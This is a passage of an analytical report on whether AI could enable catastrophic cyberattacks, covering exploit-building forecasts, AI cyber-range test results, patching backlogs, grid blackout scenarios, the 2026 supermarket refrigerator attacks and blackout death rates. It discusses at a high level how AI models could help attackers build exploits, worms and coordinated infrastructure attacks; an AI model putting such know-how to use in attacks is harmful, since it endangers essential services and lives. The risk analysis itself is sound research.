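Respondents compared two scenarios. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, a study found that AI enabled 25% of individual professional hackers to build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents assumed by default that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards. The median probability of at least one worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold,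 to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first big attack, gave an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The agreement between the survey and the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents had read a 16-page version of the report before they answered. The survey used experts who happened to be available, some of whom had commented on drafts. Nobody can check how accurate the forecasts are, because they depend on a study that was never carried out.

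Halstead and Righetti also warn that the survey predates Mythos. When they ran it, the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both dates now look too late. The damage estimates are less affected, because they concern what would happen if AI reached that level, regardless of when. But they could also be out of date if defenders have since gained more from AI than respondents expected.

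According to the report, AI has not met the scenario's condition, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. If that also held for Mythos Preview, which AISI does not promise, a comparable model would become available to anyone between August and November 2026.

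Some worms might not need an elite exploit. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers described a prototype worm that uses AI to choose how to attack each computer it reaches. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports their claim that it could target any known flaw, and that it spread across a test network without human help. The network was virtual and isolated, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Such a worm would depend on finding unpatched computers, of which there are many. The GovAI estimates exclude worms that rewrite themselves after release, so they could understate the total risk from worms.

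### What the tests measure

AISI tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor have since taken over AISI's harder network, though it was undefended.

These results show that a model can carry out a long attack coherently. But a test range has to contain a way in to measure anything, and a real company's network may not have one that the model can find. Real defenders can also cut off an intruder partway through an attack.

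The ranges also test a different skill from the one in the worm report. Breaking into one company takes many steps that depend on that company's network, whereas a worm needs an exploit that works almost everywhere. Tests of exploit-building are more relevant to worms. Mythos Preview did best on two academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and built far more working Firefox exploits than earlier models. An exploit that works only when someone visits a malicious website would not count as elite, though, even with Firefox's huge number of users.

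### What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers use AI a lot, but people still seem to make most of the important decisions. Orange Cyberdefense found no AI-run attack among the extortion cases it tracked, and people chose the victims in the ARTEX attacks. Halstead and Righetti ran their second survey partly so that respondents could take into account a report Anthropic published in 2025 on hackers who had misused its models for espionage.

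Google's Project Zero team keeps a public list of zero-days that attackers have been caught using. Halstead and Righetti searched the list for elite exploits and found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The United States and its allies developed some, companies that sell spyware to governments developed others, and one came from a prize-winning security researcher. These cases show no sign of lone criminals building elite exploits.

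The increase in 2025 came before Mythos Preview, when models were still poor at building exploits, so it may not be an effect of AI. Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model to do the analysis, and nobody outside has checked it. The list includes only attacks that someone noticed. The NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years before the public heard of it, so a state stockpiling AI-made exploits in 2026 might not show up on the list for a long time.

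The evidence so far is consistent with AI making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a rare, very large attack, which can come with little warning. WannaCry, for example, struck four weeks after the exploit it used became public.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The same models that build exploits also help defenders, and the best figures on how much they help come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

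Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. According to a running count by Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws there by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, many without that check, and as far as it knew the maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight. In May they had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or about one in seven. The backlog has grown a great deal since then, and there is no sign that maintainers are catching up.

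Some of this has innocent explanations. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may miss fixes that they don't announce. Some of the reports will also turn out to be wrong. But Anthropic admits its reports are adding to an overloaded system. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier is more suspicious. He finds it strange that people had patched so few of the flaws, and he objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without seeing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped, because attackers could find flaws with other models.

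A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. In 2017, WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and NotPetya struck after 105 days. Attar and Habib say the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has now fallen to 11 days. That average can only include flaws that attackers exploit, but it suggests that system owners have much less time to install patches than they had in 2017.

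Many owners are slower than that. In October 2025 the technology company F5 disclosed that hackers had stolen information about flaws in its products. A day later, researchers counted more than 600,000 unpatched F5 devices that anyone could reach over the internet, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Many of those owners will have installed the patch later, but others never will. Rob Joyce, former head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, has pointed out that much of today's technology is too old for its makers to support or belongs to organisations without the staff to update it, according to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*.

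This matters less for worms than it might seem, because the most widely used software tends to come from large companies that can deliver updates quickly. One exception is wolfSSL, security software inside billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The developers have fixed the flaw, but each device still needs the new version.

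### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches quickly has its own risks. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported by CNA. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of another security company, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

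American officials blamed this rush for that month's run of outages. Senator Mark Warner said that organisations were applying too many fixes at once to systems that couldn't handle them, and that the outages were not the result of a cyberattack. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that the Microsoft failure alone lasted more than 24 hours.

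However, the explanation is well supported only for the NSA's outage, the only one with a public link to AI according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency was patching a flaw that people had found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and said its failure had nothing to do with AI. JPMorgan Chase, whose customers also lost services, blamed a software bug, and the aviation authority traced its problem to a flood of data from routers in two states. Clayton also told a House hearing that there was no indication so far that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

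Even if the NSA's outage was the only one that patching caused, it shows the choice that operators face. A hospital that installs a patch within hours may break its own systems, but spending three weeks testing it first may give attackers enough time to strike. The government also has fewer people to help operators decide. Mother Jones reports that America's main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration.

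Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works at an investment firm, still thinks AI is a "more valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. The Firefox figures support her view for companies that write their own software and control its updates, but current evidence suggests that AI helps attackers more when the targets are open-source projects or old equipment.

### What would settle it

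The most useful test would be the hypothetical study described in the GovAI survey. Researchers could give a group of moderately skilled hackers the strongest available model without safeguards, keep them in an isolated laboratory for three months, and count how many produced an elite exploit. Comparing them with a second group that lacked the model would show how much the model helped. The study should also measure whether the hackers could carry out the rest of an attack, since that ability could determine whether the yearly risk rises slightly or triples.

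It would also help to know how often two separate AI searches of the same program find the same flaws. If they mostly do, the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic has reported and nobody is known to have fixed are roughly the ones attackers will find next. If each search finds different flaws, fixing those from one search does less to stop an attacker who has run another. Counting the machines that have installed each important patch after 10, 30 and 90 days would be more informative than counting the patches developers write.

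Exploit prices may give the earliest warning. The broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for an exploit in 2019 and up to $7 million by 2026. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that better security has made elite exploits harder to find, though buyers may also value them more. Either way, AI had not made them cheap by mid-2026. A sharp fall in prices, together with more elite exploits on Google's list, would be strong evidence that AI had made them cheap.

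## Whether a cyberattack could stop essential services for weeks or months

A power company's industrial control systems, which open switches and run generators, are usually separate from the computers it uses for email and billing. An exploit that works on millions of computers therefore does not by itself turn off anyone's electricity. In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, Robert Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that attackers would probably enter through the office network. They would then have to find a way into the control systems, work out which equipment matters and develop a way to disable it. Knake expects this to take many months or even years and to require a team with a wide range of skills.

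Many control systems run on computers from a generation ago that were designed without security in mind and can't be updated, and anyone can reach some of them over the public internet. In April 2025 hackers used a weak password to open a valve at a Norwegian dam, according to Power Magazine, though they did little physical damage. Intruders should in theory be easy to spot, because each device in a control system does one job and exchanges routine messages with a few others, but Knake thinks a determined and capable attacker would probably get past an American utility's security. His figures stop in 2016. Utilities have had a decade to improve since then, but language models have also made it easier for attackers to study unfamiliar equipment.

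Attackers can also stop a service without controlling the equipment that provides it. In 2021, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It paid a $4.4 million ransom, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*.

### Spare parts, manual control and restarting a grid

A backup can restore deleted data, but if an attack wrecks a generator, someone has to find a replacement, transport it and install it.

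Large power transformers are among the hardest parts of a power grid to replace. They raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it at the other end. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build most to order, and delivery can take more than a year. Knake mentions a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages. Congress told the Department of Energy to study a national stockpile, but government auditors found in 2023 that the department had set no practical objectives or timetable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*.

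Operators can shorten a blackout by running equipment by hand. Knake cites an analysis of a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid that found operators there limited the damage mainly this way. Most experts think manual operation would be difficult in the United States, where the grid is more complicated and some newer systems may lack manual controls.

Even an undamaged grid takes time to restart. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans, so engineers begin with the few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams, and use them to start the others. They then reconnect customers in stages, because the grid will shut down again if supply and demand do not match. In 2003, an accidental failure in north-eastern North America left 50 million people without power for up to four days.

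Knake expects a successful attack on the American grid to cause blackouts lasting days in most places and up to several weeks in others. The longest of these would reach the lower end of link 3, where essential services stay down for weeks or months. He acknowledges that others describe worse scenarios, in which shortages of food and water cause society to collapse, but he thinks the authorities could prevent the worst effects.

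### How long past attacks have lasted

| Attack | Who was affected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009 | One nuclear programme, and no public service | No outage |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 people | About six hours |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv | About an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel customers in the eastern United States | Five days |
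| A small British power plant, July 2026 | No electricity customers | Four days |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | About 700 victims, mostly shops | Six hours of heating at some shops |

The 2015 attack on Ukraine was the first known case of hackers causing a blackout. UK Construction Media reports that it affected 225,000 people, while the insurer Allianz (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of homes, so the number of people may have been higher. In both accounts, the blackout ended within a day.

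Stuxnet shows that software can destroy machinery, but to black out a country, attackers would also need many pieces of equipment to fail at about the same time. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Stuxnet's makers did not need particular centrifuges to fail at a particular time.

The British plant was a gas-fired generator of about 15 megawatts. LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat* reports that press accounts blamed hackers linked to Iran, though the British authorities had not named a group. The plant was out of action for four days, according to TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*, but it was too small for its loss to affect the wider grid. An attack can therefore shut down one site for days without anyone losing power.

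In January 2026 a much stronger attacker, US Cyber Command, reportedly switched Venezuela's power off and on again during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. Bahrami and colleagues describe the blackout in Caracas as brief. But the Americans only needed a short blackout, so its length is little evidence of how long they could have kept the power off.

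Weather has disrupted the US power grid much more than hacking has. In 2016, American utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy, none of which affected customers, while 41 weather events cut off power to 5.2 million customers. McDonnell (2026) wrote in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the country had still avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. But this record, like the past losses that sceptics cite, comes from peacetime.

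### What a $100 billion blackout would take

An attack on the American grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, according to van der Merwe's July 2026 GovAI report, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* The report estimates that this would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

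In 2015, a cyberattack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 people for a quarter of a day, or about 56,000 person-days. A scenario in which 100 million people lose power for seven days comes to 700 million person-days, roughly 12,000 times as many.

GovAI examines two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascading blackout and keep it going while engineers tried to end it. Both are hard because attackers must coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither has a single technical bottleneck comparable to the elite exploit that a destructive worm needs.

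GovAI therefore doubts that the $100 billion scenario should trigger expensive safeguards designed for it alone. An AI system that let low-skilled hackers carry out such an attack would probably be more dangerous in other ways. The strongest states may already be able to carry one out, and outside an active conflict they have good reason to fear retaliation, so GovAI finds it unclear whether making the attack easier for them would raise the risk. It considers attacks that do $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier, and thinks $10 billion is a more useful warning level.

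The best-known earlier scenario is *Business Blackout*, which the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published in 2015. Hackers attack generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. lose power. Insurance Journal reports a cost of $243 billion, rising above $1 trillion in the most extreme version. According to Fortune (2015), the blackout lasts about four days, and the extreme version has twice as many generators out of action for the same time. Knake notes that the attackers succeed if they take down only 10% of the generators they target.

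Dividing each cost by the number of person-days shows how much the estimates differ. The 2003 blackout is a real case to compare them with. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Blackout | People | Days | Cost | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | 4 | $4 billion to $10 billion | $20 to $50 |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 | $100 billion | About $140 |
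| Lloyd's main scenario | 93 million | 4 | $243 billion | About $650 |

Lloyd's assumes that a day without power costs at least 13 times as much per person as it did in 2003, partly because it includes damaged equipment and disrupted supply chains. At the Lloyd's rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cost $100 billion after a day and a half. At the 2003 rates, it would take three to seven weeks to cost that much. These estimates are rough because the daily cost probably rises as backup generators run out of fuel, but they show that a blackout's cost is a poor guide to its length. Even the trillion-dollar version of the Lloyd's scenario ends within a week, too soon for link 3.

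Lloyd's called its scenario technologically possible but not necessarily likely. Fortune reports that it used a benchmark of one such event in 200 years, or 0.5% a year. No similar attack is on record, so nobody can check that figure.

### Hundreds of supermarkets in one night

Attackers have already hit hundreds of sites at once, though these were supermarkets. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers in France and made the units heat up. The Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). Refrigerators at Intermarché shops stayed at 50°C for six hours (*Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50C; causing fires, food losses*, 2026). Intermarché's parent group expected to lose several million euros. Prosecutors said the attack had started fires, but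 the group had no reports of any at its own shops (Eastern Eye, *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*).

Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. They may not have needed it. The controllers were reachable over the internet, and the manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of its affected products were too old to receive security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

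Three weeks later, a second wave of attacks hit supermarket refrigeration systems in at least nine other European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had used the same flaw again, and that no patch was available for many of the freezers. A Belgian refrigeration company said a thorough repair would need physical changes to the units as well as new software, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026).

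People could still buy food. In France the attack affected 80 of Carrefour's 6,000 shops. In November it affected 15 of Carrefour's 700 Belgian shops and seven of Coop's 800 Swedish shops, according to The Free Press Journal's *Fresh Cyberattack Hits Supermarket Freezers Across Europe, Stores Forced To Dump Food*. These were about 1% to 2% of each chain's shops in each country. Most of the Belgian company's customers had already moved to a more secure connection after the French attack, and its technicians worked through the night to disconnect the affected units.

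GovAI's constraint still holds after this example, but it depends on how much the targets differ. The hackers reached hundreds of targets by repeating one attack, because the controllers were similar and exposed in the same way. The American grid has 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, with different equipment and different ways in. Attacking 100 varied sites is closer to carrying out 100 separate operations and making them all succeed at the same time.

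Solar panels and batteries are spreading the grid's generation over many more places. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that this can make the grid more resilient, because an enemy would have to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout. This works if the targets differ from one another. If thousands of solar sites use the same controller, or are controlled by the same company's computers, they could fail together as the refrigerators did.

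### Could AI do the coordinating?

Bahrami and colleagues offer the most direct argument that AI will remove the constraint. They first explain why cyberattacks have achieved so little in war. People can study, write exploits for and attack only so many targets at once, and they need time to replace a tool after defenders have learned to block it. Attackers who want more speed, intensity or control also usually have to accept less of the other two.

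The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 illustrates these limits. Russia launched cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy networks at the start, but they were small and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russia's hackers later turned mainly to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes, which did far more physical damage than the cyberattacks.

Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to lift these limits, since they are limits on human work. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. They argue that if AI lets attackers strike faster than engineers can make repairs, even repairable damage becomes permanent in practice.

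A simple formula shows what this would require:

Average number of sites out of action = successful attacks per day × average repair time in days

To keep 100 substations out of action, attackers would need 400 successful attacks a day if repairs took six hours, as in Ukraine, but only three or four a day if they destroyed equipment that took 30 days to replace. AI would therefore have to increase the number of attacks enormously to sustain a long blackout through software alone, but much less if the attacks broke machinery. These figures assume that attackers can keep getting in, which would become harder with each attack as operators disconnected equipment and switched to manual control where they could.

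The paper makes a conceptual argument from past cases and AI benchmarks, and does not show an AI sustaining such a campaign. Its authors wrote it shortly before Claude Mythos Preview was announced, so they may have underestimated how soon AI would be able to do some of the work. But two of them work for Dreadnode, which develops AI hacking tools, and two for Cisco, which sells protection against attacks.

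In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that it was uncertain whether AI had made attacks larger or more severe overall. Test results have since made the first conclusion out of date, at least on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed two AI Security Institute ranges, one of which simulates an industrial control system.

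That result suggests AI can get from computers to machinery at a single site. Such a test does not require a model to prepare and launch simultaneous attacks on 100 sites with different equipment. A simulation also does not reproduce everything that can go wrong with real machinery, which is presumably why Stuxnet's makers wanted a physical copy of the centrifuge systems.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that AI could eventually run whole attacks at great speed and scale. It also argues that if the strongest AI is expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to check everything they own, while attackers can concentrate on a small part of it.

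Defenders also have to coordinate their response. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* criticises the American government's handling of much smaller incidents, particularly its central leadership and coordination between agencies. An attack that hit electricity, telephones and fuel at once would require far better leadership and coordination. AI might therefore lengthen an outage by causing more emergencies than the authorities can handle, even if no single attack was very sophisticated.

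### What officials expect by 2028

In its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it was "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The NCSC also expects Russia, China and other states to use AI routinely in their operations.

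Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said there was a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He blamed old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long, and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than new kinds of attack. In June he had warned that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones.

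These are warnings about link 2. The refrigerator attacks fit them closely, except that no role for AI has been confirmed. But ransomware could stop one power station for days without causing a blackout, as happened at the small plant in July. British authorities dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May and attributed about three-quarters of them to states, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). Britain had no national blackout in that time. A sharp rise in such incidents would be expensive and dangerous, but the forecast does not include essential services failing across the country for weeks.

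In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called a cyberattack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps within one to five years. Other officials thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous. Neither view includes an estimate of how long services would be down.

After the French attack, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, said it was plausible that AI-powered attacks would hit power, banking, internet or water systems within a year. He recommended that people prepare for two weeks of disruption, which is only the shortest failure that would count for link 3. Tom's Guide points out that he gave no evidence that such an attack was coming.

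### Several continents at once

No power line connects North America's grid to Europe's or Asia's, so one blackout could not spread around the world through power lines. To cause a worldwide blackout, attackers would have to find a weakness that all the grids share or attack each grid separately.

The second wave of refrigerator attacks shows that a shared weakness can cause physical failures in many countries on the same night. Disruption can also spread through trade. BlueDot Impact writes that NotPetya caused a week-long stoppage at Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. So a failure in one region could delay fuel, food and spare parts elsewhere, even in places that still had power.

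If four billion people lost power for a month, the total would be 120 billion person-days, about 170 times GovAI's scenario and two million times the 2015 attack on Ukraine. Software spreads easily enough that this scale alone does not make such an attack impossible. But the attackers would have to disable very different grids and keep them down for weeks while engineers tried to restore power. A state would also have little reason, except perhaps in a world war, to black out several continents that include its own allies and trading partners.

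On present evidence, a capable state could probably black out a large region for days, and might extend the blackout to weeks if it destroyed enough equipment or kept attacking. There is very little evidence that anyone could do the same on several continents for months.

### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Grid operators could learn a lot about how long a blackout would last from exercises that require no AI. Knake recommends yearly exercises in manual control. If operators combined these with practice restarts and timed each part, they could base their estimates on better evidence than the 2003 accident or an insurer's scenario. The exercises should include regions where telephones and control computers are also out of service.

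An inventory of large transformers and their spares would help estimate how long outages from physical damage could last. If a region has 20 compatible spares and attackers could plausibly destroy five transformers, link 3 looks unlikely there. If it has only two spares, a single successful attack might cause outages lasting months in areas that depend on the transformers that can't be replaced. Much of this information would have to stay secret, but governments could publish how long they expect repairs to take.

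Researchers could test the coordination constraint directly by simulating ten sites with different control systems and active defenders. One small team would attack using the best AI without safeguards, and a second team of similar skill would attack without it. Researchers would mainly compare how many sites each team could keep out of action for a simulated month after the defenders had started repairs. If the AI team could disable one site at a time but never ten together, GovAI's constraint would still hold. If it could disable all ten at once, and adding more sites barely slowed it down, governments would have good reason to treat a long regional blackout as a serious risk even from attackers much weaker than a major state.

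The risk to several continents depends more on how much equipment they share. Regulators could measure how much generating capacity in each region relies on the same model of controller or receives commands from the same company. They could also check how many of the vulnerable refrigerators are still online a year after the French attack, to see how quickly owners replace old equipment once they know someone is attacking it.

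## How many people would die, and whether survivors would recover

Ransomware and power cuts mostly kill people who were already ill or frail, and their death certificates rarely mention the attack or power cut. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number who would have died anyway.

### When hackers hit a hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

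The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital under attack sends some new patients elsewhere, and those it still accepts may be more or less ill than usual. They compared the death rate of the patients already there with that of patients whose stays had ended in the five weeks before the attack. People in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at similar hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

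Neprash and colleagues found that an attack on a hospital raised a patient's chance of dying there by 1.27 percentage points, or by 1.40 points when they instead used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison group. The average chance was about 3.7%, so these are relative increases of 34% and 38%, or about one extra death for every 75 patients.

SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total is small because few hospitals were attacked. Deaths among patients with other insurance would add to it. But the earlier draft found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the people who died may have had only weeks to live.

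Other hospitals also limited the harm. Attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). According to the draft, neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, and neither the draft nor the published version found a clear rise in deaths at those hospitals. Similarly, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals in England admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the 2017 attack, while activity across the whole health service barely changed.

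An attack on every hospital at once would remove that protection. If 500,000 people were in American hospitals at the time and an extra 1.3% of them died, that would be 6,500 deaths. Most hospital patients are younger than Medicare patients, which would lower the number, but ambulances would have nowhere else to go, which would raise it. Even if ten times as many people died, that would be about one American in 5,000.

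Deaths are only part of the harm from hospital cyberattacks. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies and Reddit posts by patients and staff in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. They describe cancer patients whose radiotherapy machines stopped working and stroke patients for whom a short delay was decisive. A 2024 attack on a British laboratory company reportedly caused 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. The studies measured outcomes too different to combine into a single estimate.

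### When the power goes out

Anderson and Bell's *Lights out* (2012) is the best-known study of deaths from blackouts. It examines the New York City blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003, using a statistical model of deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005 that allows for weather, season and long-term trends. Anderson and Bell estimate that accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, or about 90 excess deaths in total. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists some suggested causes: lifts and subways stopped, so frail people had to climb stairs and walk; ambulances took longer to arrive; and pharmacies closed.

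In April 2025 a blackout lasting about ten hours hit Spain and Portugal. Officials confirmed eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained models on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used the most accurate one to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. Over three days, Spain had an estimated 167 excess deaths (95% interval 28 to 300), many among women over 84, and Portugal had no clear increase. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but their interval included zero.

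Over the full week, there was no longer a clear excess of deaths in Spain. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that the blackout may have killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. That does not seem to have happened in New York, where the risk of death stayed high for the rest of the month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. The same study found that deaths in Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma were about 25% higher in the first week and 10% higher over 30 days.

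Link 3 requires essential services to fail for weeks or months, and none of these blackouts lasted nearly that long. The best evidence about a longer blackout comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the electric grid in September 2017. Residents went without power for an average of 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again after a month, and that flooding interrupted water and sanitation for about half the population.

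The first official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64. A study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government raised it to 2,975, and a later review of several estimates put it between 3,000 and 3,500, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. The estimates differ partly because many people left the island, which changes how many deaths to expect among those who stayed. The highest well-known figure, 4,645, comes from a household survey with a margin of error from about 800 to 8,500.

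All these totals include people killed by the storm and its floods, so the power failure caused only some of the deaths. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico's health system* calls the long outage and the lack of a disaster plan "partly responsible".

The table divides each central estimate by the population (roughly 45 million in mainland Spain, 8 million in New York City and 3.3 million in Puerto Rico) and by the length of the outage.

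| Blackout | Length | Excess deaths | Share of the population | Deaths per 100,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 10 hours | 167 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.9 |
| New York City, 2003 | 1 to 2 days | 90 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average | 2,975 to 4,645 | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 700 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

The three places had very different weather, hospitals and levels of wealth, but each lost about one person in 100,000 for every day without power. The estimates are so uncertain that this close agreement is partly luck. At that rate, a year-long blackout would kill about 0.4% of the population, which is more than a million people in the United States or about 30 million worldwide.

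Thirty million deaths would make this one of the worst disasters in history, but would fall far short of link 4, in which deaths reach a large share of humanity. The daily death rate would rise steeply, though, if food and clean water ran out. Puerto Rico also had help from a country that still had electricity. Its dialysis centres, for example, brought in generators, medical supplies and water filters from the mainland. In a worldwide blackout, no such outside help would be available.

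### Would 90% of Americans die?

People who warn about attacks on the power grid often say that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing electricity. For that to happen, people would have to die about 250 times faster than they did in the blackouts above.

The claim that an electromagnetic pulse could lead to the deaths of up to 90% of Americans within a year goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Such a pulse is a burst of energy, for instance from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on these pulses, about a novel by William Forstchen, later published as *One Second After*, in which most Americans are dead a year after a pulse attack. Graham replied that nobody had experience of losing infrastructure on that scale, but he thought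 a mainly rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. In 2017 Graham and a colleague, Peter Pry, gave Congress the 90% figure, and many people have since repeated it as the finding of an official study.

The 90% figure comes from a rough guess at how many people the land could feed without modern industry, not from a model of hunger, thirst or disease. The US population in 1860, before electric power, was about 31 million, which doesn't show the most people the land could support. The country was exporting food at the time, had plenty of land that nobody had yet farmed, and grew crops that yielded much less than today's.

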